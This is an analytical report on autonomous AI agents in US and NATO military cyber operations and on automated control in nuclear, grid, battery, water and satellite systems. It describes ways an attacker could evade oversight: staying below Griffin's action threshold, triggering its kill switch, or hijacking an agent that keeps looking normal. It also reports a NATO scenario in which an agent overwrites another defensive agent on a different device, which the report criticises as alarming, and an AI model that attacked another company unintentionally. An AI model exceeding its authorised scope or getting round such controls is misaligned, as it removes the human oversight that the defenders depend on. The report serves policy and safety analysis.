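The report reprints a scenario by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott that follows one agent for 28 seconds. The timings are invented. After a fifth of a second, the agent detects probable malware and contacts headquarters. At three seconds it has received no reply, so it queries two neighbouring agents. At ten seconds it stops waiting. Because its detection is uncertain, it isolates the suspect program and monitors it. At 23 seconds one of the neighbours replies with an invalid signature. The agent concludes that the enemy has captured this neighbour, and at 28 seconds it replaces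 the neighbour with a copy of itself.

The first half of the scenario is sensibly cautious, but the ending is alarming. Elsewhere in the report, Kott and colleagues allow an agent to take destructive action only on its own computer. Here it overwrites another defensive agent on a different device because of one bad signature, which an enemy might cause by corrupting a single message. If the overwriting agent were the captured one, it would spread the infection using valid credentials. Kott and colleagues suggest limits, such as requiring several agents to approve any copying, and say that these need more research.

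### Open problems and early prototypes

Kott and colleagues call the architecture an initial assumption and acknowledge its gaps. It doesn't specify how agents negotiate, how an agent revises a plan already under way, or how it monitors its own security. Their list of research problems includes when and how people should overrule an agent, what an agent should do to fail safely, and whether the usual methods of checking software can be applied to what an agent has learned.

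The NATO design laid out three phases of work, expected to take eight or nine years in total. The first covered planning and action, the second learning, and the third stealth, trustworthiness and cooperation with people. This order makes it easier to build a demonstration, but it delays the properties that matter most if an enemy is hunting the agent.

An international working group built the first prototype in 2021. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke et al., 2023) describes it as a self-contained demonstration in which the agent responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together, but little else.

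A harder test followed at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022. Blakely, Billings and colleagues report in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* that six teams competed while monitoring simulated local power grids, and that three of the teams, chosen at random, had a prototype agent. Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that developed the prototype, said that every team kept its grid online, so that result can't show whether the agent helped. The evaluation also drew on the teams' own reports, and with only three teams in each group, even a large difference could have been luck.

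The prototype also had much less autonomy than the design calls for. According to Potomac Officers Club's *ANL Computer Defense Software Prototype Tested at NATO's Cyber Defense Exercise*, it recommended next steps to its users. Neither test had an agent operating alone on a vehicle while an enemy searched for it.

### What the US military is using in 2026

Most public information about military agents in 2026 comes from American officials, who often describe plans and working systems in the same speech, so the table separates the two.

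| System | Status in late 2026 | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington's agents | In use under human supervision | The Army's part of the military network |
| Project Griffin | Pilot; the Army announced two suppliers in October | Security tools that can isolate computers, block traffic and install patches |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Early development; the Army has sought contractors | Adversaries' computer systems |
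| GenAI.mil | In service | Text and files that staff give it, up to controlled unclassified information |
| Maven Smart System | In service | Intelligence feeds, live video and data on available weapons |
| Agent Network | Launched in June; testing continues during development and fielding | Intelligence and operational systems, from which it prepares options for commanders |
| COA-GPT | Research testbed | Battle plans in experiments with soldiers |

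COA-GPT is the furthest from service. Soldiers use it to work on battle plans with AI agents, partly by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy ones, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* puts the unit at eight to ten people. By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the military network every day, along with agents that play the attacker in tests. The command's earlier roadmap, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, did not reach semi-autonomous agents until 2033.

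The task force trains each agent to do an existing human job, such as network analyst, to the same standard as a human. Agents begin in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and move to the Army's network over time. Humans check the work and retrain an agent that gets something wrong. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that a board decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. In October, agents were still not allowed to do any task unsupervised, and the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all work had a "human-in-the-loop".

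This phrase covers a wide range of supervision. An agent that needs a person's approval for each action is hardly an agent by the usual definition. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, quotes Eubank as saying that humans are "in and on the loop". A person on the loop watches and can step in, but the agent doesn't wait for their approval. Ceder also reports that the agent teams check in with their human team daily, which leaves time for many actions on a network between check-ins.

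Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can review six months of analysis in two days with the care that went into producing it, so the reviewer will have to check a sample or trust the work.

Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed" so far (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). This is welcome but limited evidence, since the programme was six months old. It also doesn't rule out a hijacking, because a hijacked agent that ignored certain computers would still seem to be doing its job.

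The command treats each agent "just like a human operator". This rule works well for deciding what an agent may access but poorly for predicting how it will fail, because a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection and a trained analyst isn't. Eubank's remarks about the price of tokens suggest that the agents use language models, although he said the command had avoided the leading commercial ones. He has described agents that search and analyse, but hasn't specified what they can change.

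### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is a plan to let agents respond to attacks as well as find them. It grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and other companies worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific, with continuous cyberattacks. In the scenario, an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* says the Army came away with about 20 ideas and picked three: Griffin, a deception and threat-finding project, and a project using agents to test the security of the Army and its suppliers.

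In August the Army asked companies for a system that would read alerts from its many sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and respond automatically. More than 100 companies applied. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology won places in a $2.6 million pilot. World Wide Technology is working with a third company, Crogl, to connect agents to the Army's tools and data, so the Army will have to trust at least one supplier beyond the two it selected.

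The argument for Griffin is that human analysts are too slow. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army's sensors produce so much data that analysts can't piece it together quickly enough, which gives attackers time to act. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said the Army responds "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed.

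The part about data is convincing, because nobody can read every alert from a network of that size. But it supports faster detection more strongly than unsupervised action. Blocking a connection for ten minutes does little harm if the system is wrong, so it makes sense to do it automatically. But disconnecting a headquarters in the middle of an operation might do more harm than the attack, and a minute of human thought could be well worth the delay. The scenario with thousands of attacks was also invented. Several of the companies that discussed it sell the remedy, and Amazon Web Services later won one of the two places.

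Sok wants help from industry because badly secured agents would increase the Army's attack surface. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. He called a recent case in which an OpenAI model attacked another company a "reality check". Nobody had intended that attack, he pointed out, but an enemy would attack deliberately.

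### Griffin's safeguards against the NATO assumptions

The Army asked for five safeguards. Griffin must operate under zero trust, which means treating the network as already compromised and checking every request. It must keep an audit trail of every action. Administrators must be able to adjust how confident the system has to be before it takes a given action. They must also have a kill switch that stops pending actions in the higher response tiers within seconds, and an undo function that reverses the agents' commands.

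Zero trust, like the NATO design, assumes that the enemy is already inside. Of the five, it also protects the agents themselves most directly, because it should limit what a captured agent can do. How well it does so depends on the permissions the Army gives each agent. A system built to isolate computers needs permission to do so, and an attacker who took it over could use that permission to cut off the Army's own machines.

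The kill switch needs someone to press it and a working connection, and the NATO group thought that an agent in combat might have neither. Relying on the switch is reasonable for Griffin, which will run on an established network with administrators, not in a vehicle whose communications are jammed. But an intruder could shut down the defence by triggering the switch or by persuading an administrator that the agents have gone wrong.

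The undo function makes mistakes less harmful, which lowers $H_{\text{act}}$ in the earlier comparison and makes it safer to act quickly. It can restore a blocked connection, but it can't deliver a warning that should have arrived while the connection was down. Kott and colleagues expect some actions to be destructive and control them with rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may use violence, rather than relying on reversal.

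Administrators can adjust Griffin's thresholds so that in peacetime it needs more certainty before acting, and during an attack it needs less. The NATO agent would have to make that change itself. Griffin's approach is easier to oversee, but it depends on someone changing the settings in time. An attacker who worked out the threshold could also stay just below it, or push an important server above it so that Griffin acts against that server.

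The two designs conflict most over the audit trail. Griffin must create or update a service ticket for everything it does, while the NATO agent must leave as few traces as possible. Investigators need the tickets, but an intruder who can read them will learn what the defenders have noticed. The Army can probably manage this risk by storing the tickets where the intruder can't reach them.

Griffin's safeguards would be less suitable for the battlefield networks the Army is also building. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that soldiers are testing a new command platform that combines more than 40 applications and could become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets. If the Army moves agents like Griffin's onto such a platform, it will have to decide what those agents should do when nobody can reach the kill switch.

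For now, these safeguards are only requirements. The Army has asked for a kill switch that works within seconds, and the pilot will have to show whether the suppliers can build one. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said that Griffin's agents will respond with a human operator, and perhaps autonomously in the future. He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

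### A proposed offensive agent

ECHOTRIBBLE is the codename of an Army programme for agents that carry out cyberattacks. Biddle (2026) obtained documents that Army Cyber Command had sent to potential contractors and reported on them in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. According to the documents, the Army wants agents that can move through computer systems on their own, identify targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents do not show that the Army already has such agents.

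These agents would lack the NATO design's main restriction, which lets an agent destroy things only on the computer it defends. An offensive agent has to act on machines that its owner doesn't control and may not understand. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems this task is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have attacked unintended targets before. The risk is greater if the target shares a network with a hospital or a power company, and an agent may not be able to tell whether it does.

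### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has far more users than the other systems but much less direct power. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched this collection of commercial AI services in December 2025. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had reached more than 1.7 million people by September 2026. Staff use it for planning, logistics, purchasing and administration. In August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok that are allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

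Asking a chatbot to summarise a document doesn't involve an agent, but the service matters here because it gets an enormous number of people used to giving military information to language models. Cody argues that this will make them less disciplined. He cites research finding that people often tell a chatbot more than they would tell another person, and notes that military enthusiasts have repeatedly posted restricted documents on a video game's forum to win arguments about weapons.

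Cody's article is an opinion piece and doesn't report a breach. But if one user in 10,000 pasted something secret into the service each year, that would be 170 leaks a year into a system that isn't cleared to hold them. Together, the leaks could be useful to a foreign intelligence service even if none were serious individually.

The risk will grow as staff connect models to tools. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a Pentagon intelligence security official who saw many opportunities to let people "build their own agents". The official also said that tracking how they all perform would be a major challenge and that governing every one would be nearly impossible. If an organisation doesn't know an agent exists, it can't apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs.

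### Agents that propose targets

The Maven Smart System is the established American targeting tool. Its image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can then select a target, see which weapons are nearby and compare how long each would take to strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. An enemy might insert false evidence into any of these sources.

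Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, builds on the software behind Maven. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

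Kott and colleagues include two safeguards for lethal systems. A person makes the final decision, and the weapons are kept physically separate from anything an agent controls, so that even a rogue agent can't reach them. The Pentagon's announcement describes the first safeguard, which protects against an agent that fires on its own but is weaker against one that gives the commander wrong information. A commander chooses from the options on the screen and may not notice that the agents left one out or labelled a village as a depot. An enemy could exploit this without hacking anything, by building decoys that the software would classify as real targets.

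Some critics doubt that language models are reliable enough for this work. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a model performs a limited number of operations for each token it produces, and so must fail at tasks that need more. The mathematics is sound, but it limits agents less than it seems to, because they can produce more tokens or hand a calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried about a confident agent with no logbook and no human responsible for the decision.

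The value of human approval in general is disputed, but in targeting it depends largely on how much time the commander has. When agents produce options in seconds, staff can check the evidence if the commander has an hour to decide, but mostly can't if the commander also has only seconds.

### Nuclear weapons command

Public policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

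The 2022 wording is broader than the agreement with China because it covers the information that reaches a president as well as the decision. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning depends almost entirely on what the warning system and the advisers report, so an agent that filtered the sensor data or drafted the options could determine the outcome without having authority to launch. These commitments are statements of policy. No inspectors check compliance, and a later government can change them.

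A few writers have argued for more automation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin pointed out that faster missiles leave a president less time to respond, and proposed that the United States consider an automated system that could order retaliation. A milder argument is that AI could combine sensor data faster, giving the president more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, took roughly this position in 2024. He wanted AI to support nuclear decisions but said it must never make them.

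Critics of Lowther and McGiffin usually cite the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was wrong, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. An automated system might have reached the same conclusion, but its designers would have had to anticipate the case, and they would have had no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

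Cotton's position is easier to defend, but it leaves the warning and the advice exposed to an attacker. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported that some experts feared governments would adopt AI before it was ready, or that an adversary would subvert it. They also described ways better intelligence could make nuclear war less likely. The same system could have both effects, because a tool that usually gives a president better information would also be an attractive place for an enemy to plant false information.

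## Agents and automated control in nuclear, energy, water and satellite systems

Civilian operators mostly use AI to advise their staff. The two large exceptions are fleets of home batteries and some satellites, which already act on software's decisions without a person approving each one. The US nuclear regulator has proposed allowing something similar for small reactors.

CISA and its partners give examples of AI use at different layers of a plant, and in most of them the software only warns or recommends. The main exception is local control, where a small model in a programmable logic controller (PLC) may act to keep equipment in a known safe state. CISA's list doesn't distinguish established uses from potential ones, so it indicates where AI might be found but not how common it is.

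### Nuclear plants already in service

In existing nuclear plants, AI helps people search documents and review data. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team reviewing inspection data during a maintenance outage, with AI helping them judge whether they are making the right decision about components that could delay the whole schedule. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would search its technical documents with a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, though the announcement is only weak evidence that the tool works.

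People make the decisions in both cases, but the advice they get can still lead to changes at a plant. The agenda for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) workshop lists a talk by the software company Nuclearn on using AI for "50.59" documents. The 50.59 rule lets a plant's owner change equipment or procedures without asking the NRC first if a written evaluation shows that the change meets certain criteria. The talk doesn't prove that any plant relies on AI for this. If one did, a model that drafted the evaluations could help a bad change avoid the NRC's review, even if the model had no connection to the reactor.

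These tools need few new connections because they can work from copies of documents and inspection data. The NRC's cybersecurity guidance has long described a design in which a plant's most critical systems send data out through one-way links and accept nothing from less protected networks. Under this design, a tool on the office network can read plant data but can't control the reactor, because that would require an inbound link. US rules also allow only licensed people to handle the controls of operating reactors.

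### How nuclear regulators grade AI

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have worked together on new technologies since March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. In September 2024 they published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls it the first set of principles on AI in the sector from international regulators working together. The principles are neither requirements nor official guidance, and if one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others don't have to.

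The regulators distinguish automation, such as a protection system that shuts down a reactor when a measurement crosses a limit, from autonomy, a system's ability to respond to situations nobody programmed it for. They grade an AI system by how much autonomy it has and how badly its failure could affect safety or security.

| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts, or people have too little time to check |
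|---|---|---|
| Failure has little direct effect on safety | More flexibility to deploy | The operator must maintain the model so that its performance doesn't degrade |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Outputs need robust checks; an example is help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Either the AI works properly or a sturdier system limits the damage; an example is AI-optimised control and protection |

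The columns differ mainly in how much time there is to check an AI's output. An engineer may know how to check it but not have time to do so before it takes effect. A commander with a few seconds to choose from a list of targets has the same problem.

An AI system can affect reactor safety even if it isn't connected to any safety system. Regulators give the example of an AI system that studies maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, some of those trips force the reactor to shut down, and the safety systems have to work more often than they should. An attacker who could falsify the maintenance data might cause the same problem, and the extra trips would probably be mistaken for the effects of wear.

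The regulators prefer the simplest technology that works, since engineers can work out how a simple system fails. If an operator wants to use AI, they suggest pairing it with a simple safeguard that stops unknown failures from causing harm. They think the consequences of failure may be so severe for some uses that AI would be "very challenging to justify". They are less concerned about a machine that handles radioactive material inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The machine might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid.

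So far, this has required few new rules. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that the framework was "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist and a principal author of the joint paper, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough", while the agency considered more specific ones.

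Rules that can accommodate AI may still not ensure that it is tested well. Nuclear Engineering International describes several gaps in the guides. AI in a safety system would need tests of how it malfunctions and whether it fails safely, and possibly extra tests before the plant starts up. Other guides explain how to keep a control room habitable in an accident, with clean air and low radiation. That guidance makes less sense for a plant that runs with no one in the control room.

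The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't license reactors, so it can't approve or forbid an agent. It publishes safety standards that countries can adopt, and through it the NRC takes part in technical exchanges on AI with other member states. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" on its website, but the uses it describes there are modest, such as sorting reports of events at plants while experts keep the final judgement.

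### Small reactors that could run themselves

Microreactors produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. Some would arrive in shipping containers, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects customers to include remote communities, military bases and disaster relief operations. Staffing each reactor with a full crew would be expensive, so developers have a strong reason to want remote or autonomous operation.

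In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Part 53, which it describes as the first new reactor licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). The framework is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Pillsbury says Part 53 allows for smaller staffs and some remote operation and maintenance. But the rule still reserves a reactor's controls for licensed operators (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*).

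An exception applies to load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to an outside signal, usually because demand for electricity has changed. The older rules for large reactors don't permit this, but Part 53 does if something can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. A licensed operator can do this, but so can an automated control system or a protection system that acts earlier than the usual safety limits require.

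Load following, in which a nuclear plant adjusts its output to match demand on the grid, gives outside software some influence over the reactor. An attacker who took over the signal requesting these changes could push the plant's output up and down, but the system that rejects unsafe requests should keep it within safe limits. This protection works only if that system doesn't depend on the network the attacker has taken over.

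The second step is Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. It would allow both remote and autonomous operation. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor would qualify only if it held no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and if an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The average American receives about that much from all sources in a year and a half.

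The limits make sense because a reactor that has just shut down still produces decay heat equal to about 6.5% of its full thermal power, and that heat will damage the reactor if nothing removes it. A large reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power produces about 195 megawatts of decay heat and needs working cooling systems. A 10-megawatt microreactor produces 0.65 megawatts, which may escape through the vessel walls without any pump or operator.

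The NRC would call a plant "operator-independent" if its design kept it within the dose limit without operator action. Staff at such plants would hold a general licence, which requires no individual application. The NRC wouldn't run their initial examinations or require a medical check, and the plant's owner would report their names once a year. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

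Part 57 applies similar reasoning to sabotage. An owner who could show that an attack would stay within certain dose limits, even if nobody responded, wouldn't have to protect the plant against sabotage as heavily as a large one. Planning for the worst case is right against an adversary, but the result depends on the quality of the analysis. One permitted method for estimating the accident dose lets applicants leave out "excessively conservative" assumptions. An engineer might consider it excessive to assume that several systems fail together at the worst moment, even though an attacker who controlled those systems would make them fail then.

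If a microreactor is an Arctic town's only source of power, someone could also endanger people by shutting it down in January, even if no radiation is released. The dose limit doesn't account for this harm, and a design that always shuts down safely doesn't prevent it.

The NRC would keep some human control. Operators would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately, and they could break the terms of the plant's licence in an emergency because the NRC "cannot predict every possible scenario". That is a sensible reason to give people this power, and also a good reason not to leave an autonomous system entirely unsupervised. At a reactor with no staff on site, manual shutdown depends on a communications link, which an attacker may cut first. The NRC clearly expects some sites to be unstaffed, since it would require a physical inventory of certain enriched fuels at those sites at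 least every six months.

Standard reactor designs can also spread the same weakness across many sites. The NRC's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, many of them using the same few designs. The joint paper warns that AI systems installed at several reactors could fail from a common cause. A fault in one design's control software would exist in every reactor of that design, and an attacker trying to deceive a fleet's operator would have to target only one control room. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a construction permit could cover many sites or large areas, including population centres.

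The proposed rule, Part 57, could still change. The NRC called remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow them at all. An executive order required a final rule by 23 November 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then.

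### Electricity grids

Grid operators have started to use language models to read reports. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would pilot Genie, a generative AI product from the company OATI, to analyse reports of equipment that is out of service. Engineers had been reading these reports themselves, and they will still make the decisions, with Genie advising them. But the reports are text from many companies, so Genie is exposed to other people's writing in the same way as the fictional water utility's agent. If Genie missed a power line that was down for maintenance, the engineers might plan to send power through that line.

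Researchers have gone further with learned controllers for switching. A grid operator can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing compared with paying a power station to change its output. The trouble is the number of choices. If a substation has two busbars (the metal bars that lines connect to) and $n$ lines and generators, each of which can attach to either bar, the number of distinct arrangements is

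$$2^{\,n-1}$$

Ten connections give 512 arrangements. Twenty such substations give about $10^{54}$ combinations, far too many for a person or an ordinary program to search.

Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned controllers make these choices without approval on a simulated grid. Some later rounds also rewarded controllers for warning a human operator before getting into difficulty. In 2024, TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one, described a more cautious tool called GridOptions, which searches for useful switching arrangements for the next day and leaves the choice to planners. This gets much of the benefit without giving software a new way to operate the switches.

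### Batteries and inverters

Home batteries and solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Software run by manufacturers or specialist companies controls when thousands of batteries charge and discharge. Tesla, for example, says its Autobidder software automatically trades power from large batteries. Some of this software follows fixed rules and some uses learned forecasts, but both kinds can control the same range of batteries.

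On 29 July 2025, California tested a fleet of more than 100,000 home batteries. Brattle, a consultancy working for the battery companies Sunrun and Tesla, found that the fleet supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours in the evening. The companies had an interest in a good result, but this sort of figure can be checked against grid meter readings. Each home supplied only about 5 kilowatts, which is harmless alone, but the fleet's combined output was equivalent to that of a power station.

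The remote control that makes the fleet useful would also be useful to an attacker. In a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV estimated that someone who compromised 3 gigawatts of generation could seriously affect Europe's grid. More than a dozen inverter manufacturers had remote access to more than that. At California's 5 kilowatts per home, 3 gigawatts would be about 600,000 homes. DNV's figure estimates where trouble could start, but a blackout would not be certain at that level because the grid keeps reserves for sudden losses.

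In November 2024, some owners in the United States and elsewhere found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working and displayed a message about unauthorised use. The shutdown apparently arose from a commercial dispute over who could sell the inverters where. No AI was involved and the grid was unaffected, but the incident showed that someone other than the owner could shut down the inverters remotely.

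Mandatory reliability standards in North America cover transmission equipment and large plants but not individual home batteries, even though a company that controls 100,000 of them has as much power at its disposal as a large plant. A Lithuanian law addresses control more directly by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts, but that threshold excludes almost every house.

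A 2024 assessment by the US Department of Energy separated accidental failures of AI from attacks on AI, attacks using AI and compromised suppliers. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. It is less clear whether a program that schedules batteries counts as a safety component, because it might affect safety if it schedules half a million batteries but not if it schedules one.

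### Water treatment and pumping

Automatic optimisation is well established in some water systems. Bakker and colleagues reported in 2013 that about half of Dutch water supply systems used predictive control, in which software forecasts demand and sets the flow from the treatment works to match. The rest used simpler rules based on the level in the tank. In five working systems, predictive control reduced energy use by 3.1% and energy costs by 5.2%. It also made the water slightly clearer, because treatment is more effective at a steady flow. This software acts without approval for each change, but it isn't an LLM agent.

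The savings are small, which matters when a utility decides whether to connect the software to an outside supplier. If a small town spends $100,000 a year on electricity for pumping, a 5.2% saving is worth $5,200, which wouldn't pay for much security work.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer. Some have only one or two operators, who may also look after the sewers or the roads. An agent that monitored the plant overnight would help these operators more than it would help a large city's control room. But they are also the least able to check the agent's work, and their utility would probably rent the agent from a supplier that needs permanent remote access.

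The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had difficulty regulating the cybersecurity of drinking water systems. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of these systems. Three states and two water associations challenged this in court, partly over the cost to small utilities, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. In May 2024 it reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic legal requirements, and that some still used default passwords. The law requires risk assessments only from systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so a large share of utilities are exempt.

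A great advantage of water systems is that they change slowly. A town's tanks often hold many hours' supply, and chemicals take time to move through a treatment plant. When attackers took over a PLC at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand, and customers did not lose water. Some physical limits also protect people whatever the software does. *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design standard maintained by ten US states and the province of Ontario, limits the small tank that feeds a chemical pump to about 30 hours' supply, so a controller that ordered a massive overdose could add only what was in the tank.

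In a water system, a pump that stops suddenly or a valve that closes too quickly sends a pressure wave through the pipes that can burst them within seconds. Utilities install surge tanks and relief valves to prevent this, but these are reliable only if they are well maintained.

### Satellites

Satellites have had some autonomy for decades because technicians can't reach them. A satellite in low orbit may be in contact with a particular ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so it has to respond alone if a fault threatens its power between contacts. It usually does this by entering safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off whatever it doesn't need and waits for instructions. Safe mode is mostly fixed automation, and its main advantage is that it is simple.

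In May 1999, a NASA program called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers gave it goals, and it made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. During the experiment, a timing error that ground tests had missed left the program stuck, and it failed to switch off the engine as planned. The engineers intervened from the ground and later completed the remaining tests. Another NASA spacecraft, Earth Observing-1, then used onboard software for more than a decade to detect events such as volcanic eruptions and decide what to photograph next, so a bad decision would usually have meant only a lost picture.

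The most consequential decisions software now makes on satellites are about avoiding collisions. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between December 2024 and May 2025, or about 800 a day, too many for any team to approve one at a time. The satellites use tracking data from the ground to determine automatically when to move. The count is SpaceX's own, but it carries some weight because the company reported it to its regulator. It does not show how often a manoeuvre was unnecessary or made things worse.

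The satellites rely on tracking data to decide when to move, so an attacker who could falsify it might make them waste fuel avoiding imaginary threats or, with much more skill, fail to avoid a real one. This would be difficult, since several organisations track the same objects and an operator can compare their data. But debris from a collision could remain a hazard for decades. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

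Two autonomous satellites can also cancel out each other's avoidance maneuvers by moving in the same direction. To prevent this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would not. Such agreements also depend on staff being able to communicate. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX later said that a bug in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the latest warnings.

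Satellite operators are also automating ground stations. Cloud companies such as Amazon rent out time on antennas, and a customer's software can book a contact with a satellite, send commands and collect data with nobody present. This lets a small company run many satellites, but it also gives attackers two more targets, the cloud provider and the customer's account. The Viasat attackers did their damage through the ground network.

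US Space Policy Directive 5, issued in September 2020, says operators should be able to keep or recover "positive control" of their spacecraft. It also covers ground systems. The directive sets principles and leaves binding rules to agencies such as the FCC, whose licences deal with collision risk and debris.

### Comparing the sectors

| System | How fast a wrong action causes harm | Can people take over by hand? | Independent safety layer |
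|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear plant | Seconds for the reactor's power; hours if cooling fails | Yes, a trained crew is on site | Separate shutdown and cooling systems; containment building |
| Proposed remote microreactor | Immediate loss of power; any release of radiation should be small | Through a communications link, or when someone arrives | Small fuel load, and cooling that needs no pumps |
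| Grid switching | Seconds | Yes, but often too late to stop a cascade | Protective relays; automatic disconnection of some customers |
| Battery fleet | Seconds, if many change output together | An owner can switch off one battery, but not the fleet | Each battery's own protection, and the grid's relays |
| Water | Seconds for a burst pipe; hours for an empty tank | Usually, if someone can reach the site | Float switches, relief valves, small chemical tanks |
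| Satellite | Minutes to days, and often permanent | Only by radio | Safe mode |

Speed matters most on the grid. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the system collapsed about half a minute after the first large generators disconnected. European investigators traced the failure to rising voltage and found no cyberattack. An operator cannot understand what is happening in half a minute, let alone overrule an automated controller, so a person in the control room adds little protection against errors that take effect that quickly. It makes more sense for people to approve switching plans the day before, as TenneT does.

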